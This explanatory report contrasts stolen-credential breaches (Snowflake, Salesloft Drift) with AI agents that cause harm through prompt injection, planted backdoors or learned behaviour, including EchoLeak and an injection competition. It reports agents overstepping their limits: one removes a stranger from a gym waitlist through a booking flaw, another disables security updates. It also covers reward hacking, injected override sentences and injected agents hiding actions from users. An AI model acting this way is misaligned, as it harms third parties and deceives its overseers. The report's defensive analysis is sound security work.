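# Compromised accounts and AI systems that cause harm by their own decisions: how the security threat models differ

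## Threat models, accounts and AI agents

Computer security in most organisations rests on accounts. Each employee has an account, a password or key that proves who is using it, and a set of permissions that determines what that person may read, change or send. The familiar threat is a compromised account, which is a genuine account used by someone other than its rightful holder. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions such as sending mail or running code. It usually works through access that somebody gave it on purpose. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, sent its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to that response, most people in early 2025 still used AI through chatbots without tools, but a year later agents routinely ran code, sent email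 and made payments. When an agent does harm, its access may be entirely legitimate and the problem may lie in what the model decided. Here "decided" means only that the model's output, rather than any person's choice, determined the action.

Suppose a file of customer records is emailed out of a company from the account of a sales employee who has permission to send such files. This could have happened in four quite different ways.

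- A thief bought the employee's password and logged in.
- The employee had connected an agent to the mailbox. An outsider sent a message with instructions hidden in it, and the agent followed them. This is a hijacked agent, and the technique is prompt injection.
- Someone had slipped material into the data on which a developer trained the agent's model, so that the model forwards customer files whenever a certain phrase turns up. This is planted behaviour, also known as a backdoor.
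- The employee had asked the agent to get a mailing printed by Friday. The company's secure transfer service was down, so the agent emailed the whole file to the print shop. No outsider had any part in it. This is learned behaviour, which a model picks up in ordinary training.

In all four cases, the mail server's log could show the same account sending the same attachment to the same address at the same time. An unfamiliar device might reveal a thief, but OpenID Foundation contributors describe a common practice that removes even that clue for agents: employees give agents their own passwords, keys and session cookies. Audit logs then cannot separate the agent's actions from the employee's, whether prompt injection, model misbehaviour or some other manipulation caused them. Members of the group report that some private equity firms have AI assistants that log in to document and email systems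 as a partner of the firm, and that some insurers have agents that make claim decisions under a human adjuster's name. These reports come from practitioners and do not measure how widespread the practice is.

The OpenID Foundation's first remedy is to give every agent its own identity. This would distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's, but it would not show whether the agent was hijacked or had planted or learned behaviour, because in all three cases the same agent sends the file with the same key.

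### What a threat model contains

A threat model sets out what an organisation wants to protect, from whom or what, by which routes harm could come, and what the organisation trusts. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models the "attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a group of security practitioners, reduces it to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the work was good enough. The difference matters for AI agents because NIST's definition includes an attack, whereas "What can go wrong?" can also cover harm that nobody planned.

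For the customer file, the four histories differ in which item on the "what we trust" list failed. The thief succeeds because the company trusts that whoever holds the password is the employee. Prompt injection works if the company trusts the agent to read incoming mail without obeying instructions in it. Planted behaviour exploits trust in the model's supplier and training data. With learned behaviour, the company trusted that the model would pursue a task the way the employee meant. A threat model that lists only the first of these assumptions may suit a system without an AI agent, but it misses the other three cases.

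Leaving a route out of a threat model is a serious mistake because security aims to block every route. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement. To prove they had met it, designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

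Threat models usually mark trust boundaries, the lines where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Checks belong at these boundaries, as with a login page or a filter on incoming mail. Agents add more boundaries, because an agent's privileges take effect at every tool it can call. Messages between agents also cross trust boundaries, and these are poorly guarded. A person's assistant may pass a job to a specialised agent, which passes part of it to a third, and the service at the end of the chain may receive only the last agent's name, with nothing to identify the person who started it.

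### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated authorisation with an airline where a reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for certain flights. Both clerks have proved who they are, but the airline may have good reason to keep the list from the reservations desk.

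NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines authentication as showing that the claimant possesses and controls something tied to the account, such as a password or a security key. A thief who has what the login requires will therefore pass. The same glossary defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes by evaluating attributes of the person or program asking. The decision need not take the purpose of the request into account. Because the sales employee is allowed to send customer files, a message containing them goes out when it is sent from that employee's account.

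An older, wider sense of "unauthorised" does cover purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the word to any release, modification or denial of use that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. By that standard all four histories are violations, although the permission check passed in every one. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user, and called this the biggest complication in a shared, remotely accessed system. Security staff now use "insider" for someone who does harm through access the organisation granted, and some extend the word to agents.

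The standard way to limit such harm is least privilege. Under NIST's *least privilege* entry, system designers should restrict users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum access their tasks require, and an agent is such a process. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, gives a hypothetical example of what happens without it. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access across the file system for this purpose. Someone outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its access rights at the request of someone who has fewer.

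Least privilege would have saved those logs, because installing patches does not require deleting them. It helps less with the customer file. Sending files to outside firms is part of the sales employee's job, so the minimum access for the job also permits the harmful act. The company could limit the permission to approved recipients or small extracts, which would reduce the damage in all four histories, but someone would have to know in advance what the work requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, lists as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its required actions at deployment. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

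### How an agent acts

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. Suppose the employee tells the agent to deal with the morning's customer mail. The agent then works in a loop.

1. The software assembles a text. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of the available tools. The space that holds this text is the model's context window.
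2. The model writes a continuation. Part of it may have the form of a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details, for instance a request to open the inbox.
3. The software reads the tool call and executes it, presenting some account's credential (a password, key or token) to the mail server. The server checks the credential as it would check anyone's.
4. The software adds the result, here the text of the emails, to the context window, and the model writes again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

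The model itself only proposes. The software acts, and the account supplies the power to act. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, a study of agents that control a robot arm, put the model's part into one line:

a_t = π(I, o_{0:t}, c_{0:t})

Here a_t is the program that the agent π writes and runs at step t, I is the user's instruction, o is the images from the robot's camera up to that step, and c is the text that tools have returned so far, including files, emails and web pages. For an office agent, we can omit o.

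The equation shows where each of the four histories enters. A thief with a stolen login bypasses π and issues the action directly. Prompt injection changes c. Planted behaviour comes from an attacker's change to π, while learned behaviour comes from π as ordinary training left it. The equation has no term for the account, so we can know which of these happened without knowing whose access the agent used.

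Step 4 is the weak point for hijacking. A stranger's email arrives in the same stream of text as the employee's request, so the trust boundary that the mail system kept intact is lost in the context window. Developers can label the parts and train the model to rank them, and the Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends a clear hierarchy of instructions. But the model has to apply that ranking, and it may do so inconsistently, since agents can act differently even when prompts appear identical. The mail server's permission check is conventional code with a fixed rule, which is why the OpenID Foundation's contributors want more of the protection moved into that kind of code.

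The model's proposals in step 2 depend on its training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it so that outputs that earn high scores become more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings or from automatic tests, and they are a proxy for what the developers want. The six agencies give a simple example of how this proxy can fail, in which a model trained to produce answers people rate highly may invent a plausible answer when it doesn't know the correct one. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers or users intend, and it can appear long after training, during a live task. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. The agent has the permissions it needs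 to do this, and no one has tampered with it.

### Five questions for any incident

Because an investigator can learn so little from a log entry, they also need to ask who made the harmful decision, whose access was used, whether there was an attacker, what the logs would contain (including any record of what the agent read), and what would end the danger. The answers for the customer file are as follows.

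| Route | Who decided | Whose access | Attacker? | Record that could distinguish it | What would end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | The thief | The employee's | Yes | A login from an unfamiliar device or place | A new password and the closing of open sessions |
| Hijacked agent | The outsider chose the act, the model complied | The agent's, or the employee's on loan | Yes | The outsider's message among the texts the agent read | Removing the message, and limiting what the agent can do after reading such mail |
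| Planted behaviour | Whoever corrupted the training | The agent's, or the employee's on loan | Yes, perhaps months earlier | The same act whenever the trigger appears | Withdrawing or repairing the model |
| Learned behaviour | The model | The agent's, or the employee's on loan | No | A task, and no outside instruction | Tighter permissions or human approval, and different training |

A security team trained on stolen passwords is most likely to make mistakes in the last column. Changing a password shuts the thief out unless the new one is stolen too. Revoking an agent's key stops the agent, but the flaw is in the model, so the same model could cause the same harm once it has a new key. The records needed to tell the cases apart are also often missing. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where prompts and input data came from, which would help an investigator find an injected message.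 Unless someone recognises the trigger, though, this would do little to distinguish planted behaviour from learned behaviour, because in both cases the inputs look clean and the output is harmful.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports the case of an Australian man who asked an AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system did not stop one user from cancelling another's reservation, so it removed a stranger from the list. It had already exploited a flaw to book classes months beyond the normal limit. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in a notice of 11 August, added that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

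No attacker was involved. The man set the goal, and the model chose how to pursue it. It presumably had an ordinary customer's access, but a fault in authorisation let a customer cancel a place that belonged to someone else. The system's log may have shown only an ordinary cancellation. The Directorate classed the episode as goal misalignment based on what the agent did, without examining how its developers had trained it. It advised users to review and approve what their agents do, and online services to find and fix their vulnerabilities. Both measures are needed because repairing the booking system protects the gym's customers, but the same assistant could find a similar fault in a restaurant's system. The case also shows that an agent's learned behaviour can go beyond the permissions anyone meant to grant.

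### A three-way division with the model left out

Not all existing classifications of agent risks have a category for the gym case. Sun and Zhang (November 2026) divide risks by source. In their first category, a benign user gives an instruction without realising that following it in the current surroundings will cause harm. For example, an agent controlling a real robot arm was told to wipe an object with a wet tissue, and it rubbed the tissue over a bare memory module that was plainly visible to its camera. In the second category, a malicious user asks for something harmful, such as drawing a prohibited symbol. In the third, the user is innocent, but an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. For example, after reading an email stating that a robot's joint could turn only 40 degrees, an agent changed the configured limit from 320 degrees to 40.

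Three OpenAI models were tested in five configurations on 36 simulated tasks across the categories. No agent declined or asked for confirmation, and between 72 and 94 per cent of runs ended in an unsafe state, depending on the configuration. Injection succeeded 82 or 91 per cent of the time. These rates match nine or ten successes in eleven attempts, so small differences between models mean little. The complete absence of refusals is harder to attribute to chance.

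All three categories place the source of risk in the instruction (I) or the incoming text (c), and none places it in the model itself (π). The unaware user category comes closest to covering a model that errs unprompted, but its danger lies in doing what the user said. For example, the user tells the agent to wipe a memory module with a wet tissue, and the agent fails by not noticing the hazard and speaking up. The gym case doesn't fit this category, even though the man did not know what his request would lead to, because he never asked for anyone to be removed. The agent could have reported that the list was full and left it there. Planted behaviour doesn't fit the scheme either, because its source is also in the model. The scheme is reasonable enough for a benchmark, since test authors can write a hazard into a scene or an email far more easily than into a model.

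*From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, comes closer to covering harm from an agent's own decisions. It groups threats by the point at which an adversary injects influence. One of those points is the model itself, so the scheme covers behaviour that an adversary planted there, but not harmful behaviour that the model learned without one. The OpenID Foundation's list and the six agencies' guidance both cover learned behaviour, the first under the heading "Behavioral unpredictability without compromise". These differences also affect testing. A team working from the three-way division would check whether its agent notices hazards, refuses malicious requests and ignores planted emails. It would have no reason to test how the agent does its job when the request, the surroundings and the mail are all harmless.

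## Stolen logins and tokens: Snowflake in 2024 and Salesloft Drift in 2025

Intrusion with a stolen login is the oldest of the four histories, and the usual defences fit it best. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) is the standard description, an entry in ATT&CK, the public catalogue of intruders' techniques that the US research organisation maintains. It covers intruders who obtain the credentials of existing accounts and use them to enter a network, stay in it, gain higher privileges or avoid detection. Such an intruder may need no malware, in which case a virus scanner has nothing to find. Accounts whose owners have left the organisation are especially useful, because nobody is around to notice odd activity. MITRE's examples include the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the Carbanak gang, which used bank employees' logins to send itself millions of dollars.

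### Snowflake customers, 2024

Snowflake sells a cloud service that companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data. Each customer has its own instance, a separate area that its staff and contractors log in to over the internet. Starting no later than 14 April 2024, a group that the security firm Mandiant calls UNC5537 logged in to many of these instances, copied the data and demanded money from the owners. It also advertised the data on criminal forums.

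Mandiant (2024), in a guide for customers searching their logs, traced every incident it had handled to stolen customer credentials and found no sign of a breach in Snowflake's corporate systems. Most of the logins came from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and similar data from infected computers. Criminals then trade the stolen data in bulk. The infected machines did not belong to Snowflake, and SecurityWeek reported that some were contractors' computers also used for personal activities. Customers might have had no control over those computers.

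Criminals had held many of these passwords for a long time. The earliest exposure that Mandiant linked to a login in the campaign dated from November 2020, according to The Stack, so that password still worked about three and a half years later. At least 79.7 per cent of the accounts that the group used had a known earlier exposure, so customers who checked collections of leaked credentials might have found the passwords before the thieves logged in.

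Mandiant's June 2024 report on the group named three missing controls, which iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* quotes.

- The affected instances did not require multifactor authentication (MFA), a login that demands a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.
- In many cases nobody had changed the credentials for as long as four years.
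- The customers had not set up network allow lists, which restrict logins to addresses the customer trusts.

A correct password was therefore enough to log in from anywhere in the world. Any one of the three controls could have stopped many of these logins, although most schedules for changing passwords would not have replaced one stolen the week before. Mandiant saw little skill in the campaign. Its researchers attributed the wide impact to the growing market in infostealer data and "missed opportunities to further secure credentials" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024).

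Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 potentially exposed customers. Mandiant's chief technology officer said that the group had entered the instances of more than 100. The lower figure is safer for actual intrusions, because a notification only warned customers that they might have been exposed. Some coverage, such as *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024), treated all 165 as organisations that had lost data. Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and the retailer Advance Auto Parts were among the companies affected, and CyberScoop reported that the data of hundreds of millions of people might be involved. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates that the group made more than $2 million.

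How much of this was the customers' fault is debatable. The passwords were theirs and they chose to do without MFA, but Snowflake let them make that choice for accounts holding millions of records. In June 2024 the company said it was working on a plan to require MFA or network restrictions. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, found that 14 per cent of organisations in one dataset had a Snowflake administrator account with MFA switched off, compared with 37 per cent for rented cloud infrastructure. Verizon interpreted the gap as a sign that Snowflake's customers had learned from the thefts. But Descope, which sells login software, points out that Snowflake had been phasing out password-only logins since late 2024, so the lower figure may be due more to Snowflake's requirements than to its customers' caution.

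### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is a chat product from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Press and security firms describe it as an AI chatbot or chat agent. Companies connect it to the systems where they keep customer records, above all Salesforce. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without knowing anyone's password. Salesforce issues Drift a token, a long string of characters that Drift sends with each request. Anyone who sends a valid token gets the access that goes with it.

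Between March and June 2025, intruders were inside Salesloft's development platform, and they stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, dates the thefts of customer data from 8 August to at least 18 August and attributes them to an actor the group tracks as UNC6395. The campaign hit hundreds of Salesforce customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025).

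Google's investigators recovered the intruder's queries. The intruder first counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in Salesforce. One query then fetched the names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles of 20 active users, starting with the most recent to log in. Another fetched up to 10,000 support cases. The intruder then searched the stolen text for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens to Snowflake accounts. Customers sometimes paste such credentials into support requests, and Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting them was the main purpose of the campaign. The intruder also deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained.

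Although an AI product was central to the breach, no model chose any of the intruder's actions. The intruder bypassed Drift's language model and used Drift's token to query Salesforce directly. If Salesloft had replaced the model with a fixed menu of replies and kept the same connections, the stolen tokens would still have given access to the same records. In the Binance theft of October 2026, by contrast, intruders hijacked a working AI tool.

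Verizon's rules for assigning responsibility support the same conclusion. They distinguish the actor behind a breach from the route the actor took, and they count a business partner as the actor only if it initiated the incident. Salesloft and its Drift product were both routes into customers' data. Drift had standing access to the records of hundreds of companies, and one supplier held the tokens for that access. Any well-connected sales tool would have offered the same access, though AI products are adding many more such connections. Nudge Security reports that in a later breach, an intruder got into the software company Vercel with a stolen token for Context.ai, an outside service to which a single employee had granted access.

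AI models can also log in with compromised or exposed credentials. MITRE now lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to log in with compromised credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the organisation that owns the account, an outsider is still using its credentials, so the defences against a human thief apply.

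A stolen login could also be the first step towards planted behaviour. MITRE warns in the *Valid Accounts* entry of ATLAS, its companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, that a compromised credential may give an intruder write access to the materials developers use to build or run a model.

### How often breaches begin this way

Stolen credentials are no longer the most common way into a system. Verizon's 2026 report analyses more than 22,000 breaches. The earliest step that investigators could establish was credential abuse in 13 per cent, down from 22 per cent a year earlier, and phishing in 16 per cent. Intruders began by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent, which made this the most common route for the first time.

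Part of the fall is due to a change in how Verizon counts cases. It now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story, often over the phone, to get someone's help. Some of those cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old method, the share would still have fallen, but only to 16 per cent.

The 13 per cent also counts only breaches that began with credential abuse. An intruder may instead enter through a software flaw, find a password inside and use it to go further. When Verizon counts credential abuse at any stage, the share rises to 39 per cent. That figure gives a better idea of how many breaches stronger credential defences might interrupt, since such defences can also work at a later stage.

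The 13 and 39 per cent figures do not represent all breaches. Verizon draws its data from contributors and public disclosures, and this year it gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which may have changed the mix of breaches. The calculation also excludes errors and misuse, so both figures leave out insiders, the closest human parallel to an AI agent that does harm with its own permissions.

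### Defences that look for the wrong person

The usual defences against a compromised account assume that the rightful holder would not do what the thief does. If that is true, defenders don't have to judge whether sending a customer file or running a query is a good idea. They only have to find some difference between the holder and the thief, then refuse the thief access or revoke it.

MFA requires something that the account holder has and a thief lacks. An infostealer can copy a password from a browser but not a physical security key. MFA would therefore have been very effective for the Snowflake accounts, where the thieves had little more than a password. It can still fail if a tired employee approves a login prompt that somebody else triggered, so MITRE advises organisations to train their staff to accept only prompts they expect. It can also fail if a persuasive caller talks a help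 desk into resetting the second factor.

Machine tokens pose a more basic problem for MFA. When a company connects Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in, perhaps with a second factor, and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues a temporary access token and usually a refresh token, which Drift's servers can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The servers then send requests without anyone present, so there is nobody to ask for a code from a phone. SpyCloud, a security vendor, explains that MFA protects only the moment of login. A thief who copies the token afterward can use the access the administrator approved without logging in.

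Machine tokens therefore need limits. One is scope, meaning what the token allows its holder to do. Google's investigators found that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to read the rest of each company's mail. In November 2025, after Salesforce issued a further warning about another company's connected applications, ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues (2025) expanded *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines*, Mandiant's advice on protecting business software, with recommendations for tokens, service accounts and other credentials that programs use.

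### Credentials that expire

Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one, so that a stolen copy stops working. Expiry makes a credential stop working after a set time. Both limit how long stolen access is useful. In the Snowflake thefts, the stolen credentials had been neither rotated nor set to expire, so they kept working.

How often to rotate credentials is less obvious. SpyCloud, drawing on Verizon's data, reports that 73 per cent of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack, and that half of those leaks came within 95 days of it. A company that changed every password each quarter would have replaced the passwords in the older half of the leaks before the attack. Some in the newer half could still work, depending on when they leaked, and a password stolen the week before probably would. The figures also don't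 establish that the attackers used the leaked passwords, so they give at best a rough idea of what rotation can achieve.

Routine password changes also have drawbacks, and Descope cites NIST's guidelines as advising against arbitrary resets. That advice is consistent with Mandiant's complaint about four-year-old passwords if a company replaces a password when there is evidence that it has leaked. Such evidence existed for about four in five of the Snowflake accounts. More complicated passwords would not have helped, because an infostealer copies a long password as easily as a short one.

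Tokens can expire automatically and much faster, since no employee has to remember anything. But a short-lived access token gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token and can use it to get new ones. Verizon's account of the Drift thefts is also consistent with a worse possibility, that the intruders held the keys used to derive tokens and could make new ones at will. In that case, cancelling individual tokens would achieve nothing until Salesloft had also replaced the keys. If McDermott's dates are right, whatever the intruders had taken still worked on 8 August, the date of the first known queries, more than five weeks after the intrusion at Salesloft ended.

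Such changes also tend to come late. The suppliers in Verizon's sample took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. They fixed half of the cases of missing or faulty MFA in about a month, but only 23 per cent of the suppliers fixed every case.

### Places and habits

Network restrictions block access based on where a request comes from. An allow list can limit a Snowflake login to the company's offices and its private network, so that a correct password sent from elsewhere fails. Allow lists suit machine tokens even better, because a supplier's servers don't travel as employees do. Google published 20 network addresses from the Drift campaign, and 18 of them were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's own servers, the requests through Tor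 would have failed. The rule would not stop an intruder working from inside those servers.

Behavioural alert software records how each account normally behaves, such as its usual hours, devices and countries, and raises an alarm when a login differs too much from the pattern. MITRE's list of signals includes logins at unusual times, repeated MFA failures and "impossible travel", which the software detects by dividing the distance between two logins by the time between them. If an account logs in from London at nine o'clock and from Singapore two hours later, its owner would have had to travel about 10,900 kilometres at 5,450 kilometres an hour, roughly six times the speed of an airliner. Either someone else has the password or one of the locations is false, which can happen when an employee uses a VPN that routes traffic through another country.

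Innocent explanations of this sort are the main weakness of such alerts. If a company has 20,000 logins a day, two of them by a thief, and its software flags 90 per cent of stolen logins and 1 per cent of honest ones, it will average about 200 false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones. Less than one alarm in a hundred will then point to the thief. The security team can make the software less sensitive, but then it will miss more stolen logins. A careful intruder can also log in during office hours through an address in the employee's own city.

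Programs behave more regularly than people, so their accounts are easier to monitor. MITRE lists it as suspicious when a service account (one that belongs to a program) logs in interactively, as a person would, or from an unexpected address. Drift's connection should have been a good candidate for this kind of monitoring, since a chat product presumably looks up the customer who is chatting and has little need to count every record in the database through Tor. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to search their logs for unusual behaviour by the Drift connection's user, and to review its authentication records and the queries it had run. Most of that advice helped customers find out what the intruder had already taken. To interrupt the theft, an alert has to reach someone who can act before the copying finishes, and copying a table of support cases does not take long.

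### What revocation leaves behind

Revocation cancels a credential before it would expire. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which cut off the intruder's access. The last thefts Google described took place on 18 August, so the intruder had probably already taken the data.

Revoking credentials also helps only when someone knows they are at risk. In its first advisory, on 26 August, Google treated the thefts as affecting only Salesforce. Two days later, its investigators confirmed that the intruder also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google then revoked the email tokens, almost three weeks after the intruder had used them.

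Cancelling a token does not remove the data an intruder has already copied. Google therefore told the affected companies to consider their data compromised, search it for passwords and keys, replace any they found and investigate whether someone had already used them. A two-year-old support case might contain a working key to a company's cloud storage, and anyone with the stolen file could use it to log in. That would be a new compromised account in a system that had never been connected to Drift, so revoking Drift's tokens would not block access to it. Replacing keys also does not protect the customers' names, phone numbers and complaints in the stolen data, which some of the affected companies expected the thieves to use in later attacks.

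## Hijacked agents: Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and Binance in 2026

Someone who steals a token can act only while it works, but an outsider who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal one, because the agent uses its own token on the outsider's behalf. Programmers knew about this problem long before language models existed. They call it the confused deputy, a name that comes from a story about a compiler.

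### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and called it "nearly true", with inessential details changed. About eleven years earlier, a company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging information. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy*, the compiler recorded processor use in a billing file that it could write to and ordinary customers could not.

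If a customer told the compiler to write debugging information to the billing file, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no permission to touch the billing file and did not steal any. The customer let the compiler write in the customer's own directory, and the administrator let it write to the billing file. When the compiler opened a file, the operating system did not check which of the two permissions it was using.

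Hardy's remedy was the capability, a handle that identifies a specific file and grants permission to use it. If customers had to give the compiler a handle instead of a file name, the trick would fail, because the system would never have issued an ordinary customer a handle to the billing file.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent that reads an employee's mail is in much the same position as the compiler at Tymshare. It has the employee's permissions, and it reads text from people who have none. The person causing the trouble at Tymshare had to be a customer, but an attacker only has to send something that the agent will read.

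In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The recruiter supplies the CV as data, but the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

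Engineers have already solved a problem that looks very similar. Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, and attackers learned to type fragments of SQL into web forms so that the database would execute them. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the programmer send the command with a gap in it and the visitor's text separately. The database treats the text only as a value for the gap, whatever it contains.

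David C argues that this solution does not work for language models, because they only predict the next piece of text and do not distinguish instructions from data. The labels and training described in the first section make an attack harder, but they still depend on the model to apply them.

Filters for injected instructions have a similar weakness, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that even a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent.

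### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to obtain a company's internal data by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack in enough detail to establish who controlled what.

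- The outsider controlled the text of one email, but had no account at the company and could not put a question to Copilot.
- The employee controlled the question. This could be an ordinary request, such as a summary of recent mail, and the employee did not have to click on anything.
- The employee's account determined which emails and files Copilot could read.
- Copilot selected the material and wrote the answer. It retrieved the outsider's email along with internal documents, and followed the instructions in the email.
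- The program that displayed the answer controlled the connection to the internet. It contacted an outside server automatically, and its request carried the internal data.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this, including a filter for injected instructions, and the researchers got past all of them. Copilot had no tool for sending email, but displaying an answer was enough to send data out of the company. Someone who reviewed only its list of tools might have missed this.

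By the five questions from the first section, this is a clear case of a hijacked agent, because the outsider chose the act and the model carried it out with the employee's access. Changing the employee's password would not have helped. The employee would also have had little reason to report anything, since Copilot's answer did not mention the email and the only visible sign was something like a broken image. An investigator would have needed a record of what Copilot had read.

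No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Aim Security reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair in the sense that the attack worked against software companies were using, although it was researchers who carried it out.

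Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 on the standard scale from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records list the attack as needing no action from the user. The employee could indeed ignore the email, but still had to ask Copilot something for the attack to work.

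The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could also make this agent collect private data and send it out. The agent sent the data from its servers, so the transfer might not appear in any log on the user's computer or the employer's network. Customers therefore depend largely on the provider to find out whether anyone has exploited such a flaw. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against users.

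### How often hijacking succeeds

EchoLeak was a flaw in one product, but participants in a public competition hijacked agents built on each of the 13 models tested at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

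In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, and the participant wrote part of something it would read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final reply.

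Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. How reassuring is 0.5 per cent? If each attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts if p = 0.005, and after eight if p = 0.085. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they were not really. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so an attacker might succeed quickly at one task and never at another.

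In some respects, attacking was also easier in the competition than it usually is in practice. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competition did not test attacks over several turns, which might succeed more often.

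The team also tried some of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on other models, but none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model a company uses. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its hijacking rate was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. The model's family seemed to matter more, which suggests that developers can reduce the rate through training.

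Gray Swan has continued the competition, with rounds as late as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

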